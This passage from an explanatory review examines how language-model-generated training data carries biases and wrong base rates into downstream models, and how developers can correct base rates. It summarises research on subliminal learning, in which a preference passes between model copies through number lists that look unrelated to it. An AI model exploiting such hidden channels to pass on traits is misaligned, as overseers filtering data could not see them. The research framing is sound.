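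The team then asked the trained model to identify people's professions from their biographies, using equal numbers of men and women. Its accuracy rose for men and fell for women, regardless of the kind of bias or the share of generated data. If the generated biographies had simply been of poor quality, accuracy should have fallen for men as well. In a second task, the model recommended higher salaries than before for both sexes, but for all but one kind of bias, the increase was larger for men.

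It is less clear that the model inherited the proportions of men and women. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineering. A developer who counted them would have expected a model trained on this data to favour women, if anything. Yet the neutral data produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations, a task in which Spanish men gained more than Spanish women. Li and colleagues suspect that the original training text favoured men and that further training brought this out.

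The second half of the study covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture, and used real survey answers as the unbiased data. Generated data made the model worse at tasks that directly concern prejudice against a group, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, and the damage grew with the share of generated data. On less closely related tasks, generated data generally improved performance when it made up 10% or 20% of the training set, and for Spanish even at 50%. A model can still learn useful things about language from a biased dataset, and the bias does less harm when the task doesn't depend on it.

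In a further test, Li and colleagues repeated the training for several rounds, each time mixing fresh real biographies with an equal share of neutral generated ones. Despite the fresh real data, recommended salaries kept rising for men and now fell for women, the model chose Arabic candidates less and less often, and its accuracy at identifying professions eventually fell for everyone.

The same paper contains the strongest evidence against a simple version of the inheritance view. The team repeated the gender experiment with GPT-4o-mini on a larger scale, replacing half of 89,600 real biographies with biased generated ones. This time, the model raised its recommended salaries for women, lowered them for men, and recommended more women for hiring. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training for fairness had made the model favour historically underrepresented groups, and that the generated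 data reinforced this.

Supporters of the inheritance view can accept this result, since a generator with the opposite tendency should produce the opposite bias. But if either outcome counts as inheritance, the view predicts little until someone has measured the generator's tendency. As the Llama result shows, that measurement has to cover more than head counts. The two experiments also differed in size as well as in the model, so the generator may not be the only reason for the reversal.

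### Group differences that accuracy does not show

Recasens and colleagues, who had more control over the skew, also trained ordinary classifiers on their generated records and tested them on real people's records. For these tests, the prompt contained 80 real records, and the team altered a chosen fraction of them so that one group had a particular outcome more often.

The table shows their results for Compas, a dataset for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier predicts a given outcome for African-American defendants and for everyone else.

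| Generator | Macro-F1, no examples altered | Macro-F1, 60% altered | Gap, no examples altered | Gap, 60% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 12 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5 | 35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 23 | 43 |
| Qwen 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 34 | 57 |

A forest trained on real records had a macro-F1 of 0.62 and a gap of 13 points. With 60% of the examples altered, every gap was more than twice that size, but the macro-F1 scores hardly changed. A developer who compared only those scores would have no reason to prefer one dataset to another. Mistral's score, however, was near 0.5, which is about what guessing would achieve on a question with two answers, so there was little accuracy to lose.

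The individual figures also call for some caution, because the random forest's gap rises in the table but fell from 52 to 41 points in a separate comparison of four types of classifier, again with Granite and Compas. The gap grew by 4 to 10 points for the other three types. Removing race from the data greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, probably because other columns carried some of the same information.

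A skew in the generated data doesn't always carry over to the classifier trained on it, even when the skew is large and deliberate. With Mixtral and a dataset of census records, the gap in the generated data grew from 17 to 33 points, but the gap in the classifier's predictions fell from 16 to 14. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, the altered examples consistently skewed the generated data, but the effect on classifiers was smaller and depended on the generator.

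On diabetes records, the gap between age groups fell with all four generators, including from 37 points to 19 with Qwen and from 19 to 9 with Mistral. This probably isn't evidence against inheritance. Diabetes is more common at older ages, and the altered examples obscured that difference by giving the disease to people in their twenties. A forest trained on real records had a gap of 29 points, so the smaller gaps moved the classifiers further from the real pattern. A classifier trained on the altered examples would probably underestimate how much age matters.

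### When the generator writes only the labels

Developers often have plenty of real text and use a language model only to label it. Using real text removes one source of error, but the labels can still carry the model's assumptions. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained a small classifier called RoBERTa on human labels and on labels from two Qwen2.5 models, then compared the results on four tasks.

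The source of the labels made almost no difference on film reviews, which were split equally between positive and negative. RoBERTa scored 93.8% with human labels and 93.0% with labels from the larger Qwen model. The model's labels gave much worse results than human labels on two tasks with unequal classes. For political manifestos, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.5% and macro-F1 from 79.4 to 60.6 out of 100. For a set of tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 83.9% and macro-F1 from 75.2 to 56.5.

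Macro-F1 fell further than accuracy because performance dropped mainly on the minority classes. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did worse on these classes. A larger labelling model did not always help. On the tweets, labels from the smaller Qwen model gave better results.

They explain the failure by splitting the classifier's error into two parts. Let P be the true probabilities of the labels given the text, P_S the labelling model's probabilities, and P̂ the classifier's. Then

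error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + average of KL(P_S ‖ P̂),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term shrinks as the classifier sees more examples, because it learns to imitate the labelling model more closely. The first term is that model's own error, and it stays the same however many labels it produces. This is why classifiers trained on generated labels stopped improving earlier than those trained on human labels.

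The approximation shows that random and systematic mistakes have different effects. A classifier could still learn the right rule from enough examples if the labelling model misread one message in ten at random. But if the labelling model always marks calm descriptions of heart attacks as routine, more labels reinforce that mistake in the classifier. Lu and Smith used labelling models from 2024 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger training set would not remove the systematic ones that remain.

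### Habits of wording

The evidence so far comes from experiments, but AI companies also reuse their models' output when they train new ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces part of the history of one habit, its models' mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

The models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures began when OpenAI trained them to offer users a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that tended to be higher for answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, creature words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy setting, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI then found many examples of these words in the data used to fine-tune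 GPT-5.5 (fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples). GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's output, the output becomes training data, and the next model learns the habit. The fine-tuning data fits that account, but OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase the loop caused. The reward alone had already spread the words beyond the Nerdy setting.

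Other habits are harder to trace. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, with prompts no more specific than "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. Half mentioned a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels.

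One of the four models was OLMo 3, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They found 78,958 stories in the data used after the base model was complete, and only 3,053 (about 4%) contained any of the 11 words. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe this as tracing the pattern to its source documents. But Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain how often the models use them, and they don't show that a model wrote the 3,053 stories.

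If the models inherited their preference for lighthouse stories from this data, they also amplified it enormously. Many of the other stories in the data were fan fiction or contained adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that later training steers models away from both. If so, 4% may be the wrong figure to compare with. Lighthouse stories could make up a much larger share of the kinds of story a model would still write, and a preference for the likeliest of those could explain the rest of the increase. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the models' usual names, the models began to repeat new ones, which suggests that the tendency to repeat a few choices is separate from the choices themselves.

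Models from different companies also tend to give the same answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time, and when asked for any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency in ordinary text explains little of this. The models' most common answer was also the one most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 categories. If the same set of answers had appeared in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the most common answer would have made up an average of 12% of responses, rather than 63%.

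Parikh compared successive stages of training in three families of open models. The models moved furthest towards the common answers during training on example answers. Other models increasingly write such examples, so the same favourites may be spreading between companies' models. But Parikh did not test this, and some research cited in the census suggests that base models already have these favourites and that later training only brings them out.

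### Traits with no visible trace in the data

Someone searching a dataset can find goblins and lighthouses, but in *subliminal learning* a trait passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and others. The researchers tell a generator in a prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers. They train another copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. Its answer is "cat" more often than before the training.

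This is an extreme case for the inheritance view. Someone who counted, read or filtered the generated data would not find the assumption, because each list of numbers looks ordinary. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how widely the effect applies.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute the transfer of a preference for cats to a shift in the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. The prompt about cats shifts the generator's activations in a fairly constant direction. Researchers call such a shift a steering vector because adding it to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour. The shift slightly alters which numbers the generator writes. A copy of the model can most easily learn to reproduce those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, and the preference for cats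 comes with it.

Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening in both the generator and the downstream model. When they removed the shift from the generator but left the prompt in place, training on its numbers no longer passed on the preference. When they undid the corresponding shift in the downstream model, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The account also predicts which traits can spread. For four of the 16 animals they tried, neither adding the steering vector directly nor training on the numbers changed the model's preferences.

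This would also explain why the effect generally requires two copies of the same model. Different models represent "cat" by different directions, so the shift that best explains one model's numbers has no special meaning in another. Subliminal learning should therefore pose little risk to developers who use one company's model to write data for an unrelated model, but those who train a model on its own output, as Li and colleagues did with Llama, can't rule it out on those grounds.

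Nief and colleagues think the effect comes mostly from how researchers happened to train their models. Most experiments on open models used LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can take. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was very low or very high, and it vanished when the team trained all the weights instead.

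The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before training on numbers from a generator with a supposed preference for wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at the most effective rank, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

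The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. They claim more broadly that a model trained on another copy's output tends to acquire that copy's internal shift, but they report that this happens more weakly and less consistently when all the weights are trained. It is still unclear whether subliminal learning matters in commercial systems. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models.

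Even where the effect occurs, the downstream model may not acquire exactly the generator's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each generator one of 30 preferences within a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how training changed the downstream model's preference for each of the 30. In 75.3% of 900 tests, another preference increased more than the generator's own. For example, data from a generator that favoured emerald could increase the downstream model's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

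The generator's own preference gained the most in nearly 25% of tests, a figure that understates the transfer. With 30 candidates, this would happen by chance in only about 3% of tests. Related preferences also tended to rise together, so a developer who tested the downstream model only for a liking of emerald could find little change and miss the larger shift towards green.

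## The view that wrong proportions can be set or corrected

Supporters of correction argue that a wrong base rate is one of the easier faults to deal with, because a developer can measure it and the remedy is decades old. Anyone can count how many messages in a file have the label "emergency", whereas reading lists of numbers will not reveal a preference for emerald. Medical researchers often train models on proportions they know to be wrong. In a case-control study, they might recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, however rare it is, and adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses such a study as its example, and already describes the adjustment formula as well known.

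### Correcting the odds

The correction applies under *label shift*, which means that base rates differ between the training data and real use while the presentation of each class stays the same. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a message is an emergency divided by the probability that it isn't. Write y = 1 for an emergency, y = 0 for a routine message, and π_train for the base rate in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a well-trained classifier gives message x the odds

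P_train(1|x) / P_train(0|x) = [P(x|1) / P(x|0)] × [π_train / (1 − π_train)].

The ratio P(x|1) / P(x|0) measures how much more typical the message is of emergencies than of routine messages. Under label shift this ratio is the same in the real inbox, and only the base rate changes, to π_real. Dividing the equation for the real inbox by the one above therefore cancels the ratio and leaves

real odds = model's odds × [π_real / (1 − π_real)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)].

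Suppose a classifier trained on messages that were half emergencies gives a new message an 80% chance of being one. Its odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The prior odds of an emergency were 1 in the training data but are 1/99 in an inbox where 1% of messages are emergencies, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/99 = 4/99, a probability of about 4%. If 7.6% of messages were emergencies, the corrected probability would be about 25%.

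With more than two classes, the developer can correct the model's outputs without retraining it, by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its real share to its training share, then rescaling the results to add up to one. *Chord Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) describes using this correction with synthetic music. The author compared how common each chord type was in the synthetic training data and in a collection of pop songs, and added the logarithm of the ratio to the model's raw scores.

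The correction multiplies every message's odds by the same number, so it never changes how a two-class model ranks them. It can make an exaggerated probability accurate, but an emergency that the model ranks below a hundred harmless messages will still rank below them.

Whether staff should open a message with a 4% chance of being an emergency depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as opening a routine message for nothing, they should open every message with a chance above 1/51, or about 2%. On the uncorrected scale, the same cutoff is about 66%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that clinical models need calibrated probabilities partly because a hospital can then set its threshold from its own base rate and its own judgment of how bad each mistake is, which may differ from those the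 developer had in mind.

### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled cases

A hospital may not know how many of its messages are emergencies, since finding out takes expert labelling, but its unlabelled messages still contain some information about the base rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then in 5% of them in January. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray all year round, a larger share of the January X-rays must show it.

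Their method uses the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. With two classes, this amounts to knowing its sensitivity and specificity. The share of messages that the classifier flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × π_real + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π_real),

which a developer can solve for the base rate:

π_real = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

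The hospital's classifier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flagged 585 of 10,000 messages. The estimated proportion of messages that should be flagged is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%, which is correct.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which applies *expectation maximisation*, a general procedure for estimating something from incomplete data, to the classifier's probabilities. The developer starts with the training base rate as the estimate, corrects every message's probability to match that estimate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Suppose a calibrated classifier was trained on data in which half the messages were emergencies. It gives every message either an 80% or a 10% probability of being an emergency, and 23.5% of the messages in the real inbox get 80%. The estimate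 starts at 50%, falls to 26%, 17% and then 12%, and settles at about 1%.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods with small neural networks trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. The table gives their results, in per cent, for one artificial dataset and three medical ones.

| Test data | True base rate | Estimate by expectation maximisation | Estimate by confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by expectation maximisation | Accuracy, corrected with true base rate |
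|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 20 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

Even a rough estimate of the base rate gave most of the possible gain in accuracy. The gains are less impressive for diabetes and liver disorders, where always choosing the larger class would have scored 80%, more than the corrected networks did. When the base rate had not changed, correction slightly reduced accuracy, from 87.0% to 86.9% on the artificial data, so the team recommends using a statistical test to check whether the base rate has changed before applying the correction.

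These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Each class must look the same in training and in use.
- Every class that occurs in use must also occur in the training data.
- For the confusion matrix, the classifier's answers must depend on the true label. With two classes, sensitivity and specificity must not add up to exactly 100%, which is what a classifier that ignored the message would achieve.
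- For expectation maximisation, the classifier's probabilities must be close to the true ones under training conditions.
- There must be enough unlabelled cases. Saerens and colleagues got similar estimates from 100 cases as from 1,000, but at a base rate of 20%. At 1%, a sample of 100 would contain one emergency on average.

The methods fail under different conditions. Lipton and colleagues prove that theirs works even with a biased or badly calibrated classifier, as long as the classifier's confusion matrix stays the same in use. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) write in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that expectation maximisation gives better estimates if the developer first calibrates the classifier carefully, but that most modern classifiers are overconfident without this step. They add that no method of this kind is reliable when the classifier is inaccurate.

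The developer of a classifier trained on generated messages would normally measure its specificity on other generated messages, and when emergencies are rare, a small error in that figure has a large effect on the estimated base rate. If specificity is 95% on generated messages but 94% on real ones, the classifier flags 684 of 10,000 real messages, and the formula gives a base rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true one. If the real specificity is 96%, the estimate is slightly below zero. The published experiments avoid this problem because the researchers created the shift by taking more or fewer cases of each class from a single dataset, so each class looks the same in the training and test data. This is not guaranteed when the training data is generated.

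### Letting code draw the labels

A developer who controls the generator can also set the proportions before generating any text. Ordinary code draws a specification for each case, including its label, from chosen probabilities, and the language model then writes text to fit it. The caesarean system that Apartsin and Aperstein describe set the severity of each case this way, and other teams have extended the method to dozens of attributes.

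Models sample badly, so code has to draw the values. Giving the model a procedure doesn't help, because a rule such as "pick a random number from 1 to 100 and answer A if it is 70 or less" still needs a random number. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. In all 15 pairs of models that *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares, the instruction-tuned version chose numbers less evenly than its base model.

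Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, use generation from a specification to train a classifier that routes court communications to the right office. Code first draws the destination, the type of legal act, the deadline and other facts, and fixed rules derive every label from them. Because the text is generated last, this avoids the errors a model can make when inferring labels from finished text. *Patient-Zero* (2025) describes a similar process for patient records, in which rules choose the epidemiological attributes and reject impossible combinations before a model writes the narrative.

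Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, report how well a model follows its specification. They needed German hospital discharge letters to test software that removes names and other identifying details. For each letter, code drew up to about 50 patient attributes and the letter's style, length and structure. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then wrote the letter with placeholders for the identifying details, and code filled them in.

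Of 1,150 letters, 40 had broken placeholders and another 91 contained identifying details outside the planned places. In a separate check, Gemini found 88 such details. Of these, 47 were ages, mostly ones the generator had added to letters whose specification did not call for an age. The team discarded the faulty letters and kept 1,019. They were checking for personal details, so they would not have noticed if the generator had also made every patient polite, or all pain severe, wherever the specification left those traits open.

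Drawing a patient's attributes separately can produce a record of a man recovering from a caesarean section. Lehmann and Werthebach therefore make the diagnosis depend on age and sex, and the admission date on the date of birth. This requires figures for combinations of attributes, which are much harder to find than figures for each attribute alone. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and no health agency publishes a table of them. The developer has to guess many of the relationships between attributes, so the specification replaces some of the generator's assumptions with the developer's, which are at least written down where others can correct them.

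### Matching a national survey

Suitable published figures exist for some settings. *SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) used them to produce 500 artificial notes from Australian general practice, where real notes are almost impossible to obtain. Songsiritat, a general practitioner, based the cases on BEACH, a long-running national survey of what general practitioners see. He added less common conditions from the national training curriculum, such as Addison's disease, because doctors have to recognise them. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the notes from instructions that varied the type of clinic, its remoteness, the patient's circumstances and the doctor's writing habits.

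Songsiritat then compared the finished notes with the survey in 28 categories. Coughs made up 4.1% of complaints in the survey and 3.6% in the notes, while requests for test results made up 6.7% in the survey and 7.0% in the notes. Most categories were within two percentage points, much closer than when generators choose the patients. But a two-point error is large for a rare complaint. Depression was twice as common in the notes as in the survey (2.6% against 1.3%), and miscellaneous skin symptoms were three times as common. "Other" complaints fell from 40.4% to 28.1%, which Songsiritat attributes to the deliberate emphasis on the curriculum. Across all categories, the total variation distance is about 0.17, so roughly one note in six would have to change category for the notes to match the survey.

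These figures concern only the reasons for the visit. The dataset contains no patients under 18, although general practitioners treat children, so even if the share of fevers were corrected, all the fevers would be in adults. Songsiritat thinks the notes, which average 606 words, are probably longer than real ones. Nobody has compared them with real notes, because that requires ethics approval. Training on the dataset raised the score of software that finds medical terms from 0.61 to 0.70 out of 1, but the test consisted of 19 fictional notes that Songsiritat wrote.

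### Fine-tuning the generator on real answers

Another way to correct a generator is to train it further on examples from the target population. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with four small models and three large social surveys. It measures the *collision probability*, the chance that two answers to the same question match. For a typical question and demographic group, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human figure on every survey.

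Training on a smaller set could reduce variety. One model started out close to human variety, but after training on a small number of answers from one of the surveys, its answers matched each other more than twice as often as people's did. A hospital that fine-tuned its generator on a few dozen real messages could therefore get less varied messages than before.

Collision probability also measures variety rather than base rates. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% no, two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that gives 30% yes and 70% no has the same collision probability. The paper includes a proof that the collision probability approaches the human one as the model's whole distribution approaches the human one, but the reverse does not follow. A hospital with 3,000 labelled real messages could estimate its base rate by counting.

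### Unrealistic proportions on purpose

If developers can correct proportions afterwards, they can generate as many emergencies as the classifier needs to learn from, even if the proportions are unrealistic. Flores and colleagues report that many developers of medical models deliberately train on more balanced classes than they expect in use.

Lipton and colleagues recommend equal classes when the developer can choose the training cases and knows nothing about the real proportions, because this limits the weights that a later correction by retraining would use. The retraining weights each case by its class's share of real cases divided by the class's share of the training data. With two equal classes, no weight can exceed 2. But if emergencies are 1% of the training data and half of the real cases, each emergency counts 50 times, and a few odd examples can dominate the result.

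Making every class equally common in the training data can give worse results than keeping the real proportions. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), a model that counts canola branches had an average error of 0.94 when the synthetic images had the real mix of branch counts, and 1.70 when every count was equally common. A mix slightly more even than the real one had the lowest error, 0.91, but such a small difference could be due to chance.

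The simple correction also works only when nothing but the balance between classes has changed. If the developer adds extra emergencies among young people, so that the classifier learns to recognise them, the typical emergency in the training data becomes younger. This changes how emergencies present as well as how common they are. Saerens and colleagues point to the usual solution from survey statistics, which is to weight each case inversely to its chance of selection. A developer who generated the data from a specification knows those chances exactly, provided the specification was kept.

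### What the correction needs

A correction is only as accurate as the base rate it uses. The study of patient messages found an urgent matter in 3 of 70 threads, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. A message that the classifier rates as 80% likely to be urgent would have a corrected probability of 4% at the low end of that range and 35% at the high end. Flores and colleagues suggest evaluating a model across the range of plausible base rates instead of picking one. This shows the uncertainty, but reducing it requires better data.

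Features must also occur at realistic rates within each class, since the formula keeps the ratio P(x|1) / P(x|0) as the classifier learned it. Suppose 30% of a generator's emergency messages mention crushing chest pain, compared with 0.1% of its routine ones, so the ratio is 300. At a base rate of 1%, the corrected probability for a message with that phrase is 75%. If the real shares are 5% and 0.5%, the ratio is 10 and the probability should be 9%, so the developer's result is far too high even with the correct base rate and formula.

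*Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026) gives a small example from census records. Classifiers trained on artificial records had to identify real people with high incomes. Two artificial datasets had the same share of high earners, 14.7%, but the classifiers trained on them scored 0.16 and 0.056 out of 1. A third dataset had almost the real share and led to a score of 0.25, but it also matched the real rates of marriage and higher education, so the higher score can't be attributed to the base rate alone. Reweighting simulated survey respondents by age or income has the same limit. It can correct the mix of respondents, but *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) notes that the result remains biased if real people within each group would have answered differently from the simulated ones.

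Some errors of presentation are errors of proportion at a finer level. A generator might describe heart attacks and strokes accurately but produce too many examples of heart attacks. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* extends the correction to this case by treating each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and estimating their shares from unlabelled data. This method works only if the subclasses look the same in training and in use, and only their proportions differ.

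A developer with only generated data cannot check presentation. For example, patients having a heart attack might write exactly as they do in the generated texts at one hospital, while at another most of them write calmly about indigestion. The classifier would work only at the first hospital, but a test on the generated file couldn't reveal this, because the file is the same for both. Antunes and colleagues run several useful checks on their generated texts, including whether the label can be predicted from surface features such as length. Such checks can find texts that contradict their labels or are too easy to classify, but they can't show how real people write.

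Unlabelled real messages allow a partial check. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training cases to match the estimated real proportions, then comparing the whole weighted set with the real messages. Under label shift, the two sets should differ only by chance, so a clear difference means that presentation has changed. A match is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which real messages are emergencies. If the generator writes calm messages about indigestion at the right overall rate but labels them all routine, the sets will match and the classifier will miss the heart attacks. Finding that error requires real messages with reliable labels. Antunes and colleagues make the same distinction in their own system. When they know the real base rate of the answer "none of these", they adjust the system's probabilities to match it, but they offer statistical guarantees about its errors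 only when they have real cases to calibrate it on.

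## The view that unrepresentative cases matter more than wrong proportions

Correcting the base rate doesn't change the messages themselves. If every message in the file is obviously an emergency or obviously routine, the classifier has no difficult cases to learn from. People who see this as the main problem with generated data can draw on about fifty years of research on the same problem in medical tests.

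### A blood test that worked on the plainly ill

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe its history in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, a series that teaches doctors how to read research. Early investigators measured CEA in 36 people known to have advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in people with various other conditions, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. The test proved much less accurate in later studies, which included patients with earlier cancers, other cancers or other digestive disorders, and doctors stopped using it to find cancer.

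In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein used CEA as one of two main examples to explain why so many tests had proved worthless after a promising start. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* describes two faults in the studies that introduce new tests. Investigators may choose too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, or they may let the test result influence the diagnosis, or the reverse. Either fault can make sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are. The first fault came to be called spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

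Feinstein had separated this problem from the problem of a wrong base rate in an earlier article, *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. The article shows how the share of positive results that are correct depends on the numbers of patients and controls (people without the disease). But Feinstein thought a poor choice of controls was a greater problem than the effect of these numbers, and that what mattered was "the clinical composition of the tested groups, not just their sizes."

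### Sensitivity and specificity as averages

Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the condition. Write w_s for the share of these people whose case has severity s, and d_s for the chance that the test catches a case of that severity. Then

sensitivity = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + …

Suppose the hospital's classifier catches 95% of severe emergencies and 55% of mild ones. If 30% of emergencies are severe, its sensitivity is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 55% = 67%. If 90% are severe, its sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%.

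Feinstein's article reprints some real figures that show the same thing, from a comparison of thermometers with judging a fever by touch.

| Actual temperature | People | Judged to have a fever by touch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C or more | 37 | 34 | 92% |
| 38 to 38.9°C | 101 | 46 | 46% |
| No fever | 1,011 | 18 | 2% |

Touch detected 80 of the 138 fevers, a sensitivity of 58%. An investigator who recruited only people with high fevers would have reported 92%.

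Specificity is likewise an average over the people who don't have the condition, and it falls when more of them have something similar. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives the example of BNP, a blood test that emergency doctors can use to find out whether acute heart failure is making a patient breathless. In one large study, 842 patients did not have acute heart failure, but 72 of them had a chronic heart problem and were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76%, but it would have been about 82% without those 72 patients. The rounded figures imply that the test correctly cleared only about ten of them.

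Both effects can occur together. The table below shows one classifier's results on two sets of 10,000 messages, each with 100 emergencies. The classifier detects severe and mild emergencies at the rates above. It correctly labels 99% of ordinary routine messages and 70% of those that resemble emergencies, such as a description of heartburn that sounds like a heart attack. The shares are invented for illustration.

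| | Textbook messages | Realistic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that are severe | 90% | 30% |
| Routine messages that resemble emergencies | 0% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 93% |
| Emergencies missed | 9 | 33 |
| False alarms | 99 | 673 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 48% | 9% |

A developer who tested the classifier on textbook messages and correctly adjusted for a base rate of 1% would still expect about half of its alarms to be correct, but in actual use fewer than one in ten would be.

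The example doesn't show that unrepresentative cases do more damage than a wrong base rate. If the developer had also left the base rate at 50%, they would have expected 99% of alarms to be correct, so correcting the base rate removes more than half of the error. The view is easier to defend as a claim about what a developer can repair. Anyone who knows the real base rate can get from 99% to 48% with a formula, but getting from 48% to 9% requires knowing how real patients write. The base rate also doesn't affect the share of emergencies the classifier misses, which rises from 9% to 33%.

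### How much the choice of patients matters

Case-control studies recruit people with and without a disease separately, so they can easily end up with very ill patients and very healthy controls. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) used 184 studies of 218 tests to measure how much such choices distort results. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), it found that case-control studies overestimated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

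The usual measure for such comparisons is the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. Tripling the ratio to 48 makes the test look as if both figures were about 87%.

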